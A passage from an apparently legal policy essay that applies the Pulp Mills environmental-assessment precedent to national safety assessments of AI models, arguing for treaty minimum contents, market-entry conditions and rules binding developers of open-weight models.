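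If AI assessments followed *Pulp Mills*, each state would largely decide what its assessments had to contain. A government could require one test of the default model, accept the score of 20 per cent and say that it had followed its own law. The company might move to that country for the easier test, which would revive the problem of sponsors "of convenience". A model from the least careful country could reach users everywhere, whereas a tannery does little harm to people far from its river.

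Due diligence would set some limit on what a state could leave out of a study, because a careful government would know that attackers use tools. But a neighbouring state might need years of litigation to prove that a study fell short, and it could sue only if a court had jurisdiction. A treaty that set minimum contents for these studies would be clearer. It could require every study to identify the version tested, the tools and further training the evaluators used, the number of attempts, the results with and without safeguards, and anything the evaluators could not examine. States have already accepted a similar list in the high seas agreement.

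States with large markets could also refuse to admit models that lacked an adequate study, which would give developers a reason to meet the standard wherever they were based. Refusing entry would not work well for models with published weights, since anyone could download them from a server abroad. The minimum standard for those models would have to bind the state where the developer works.
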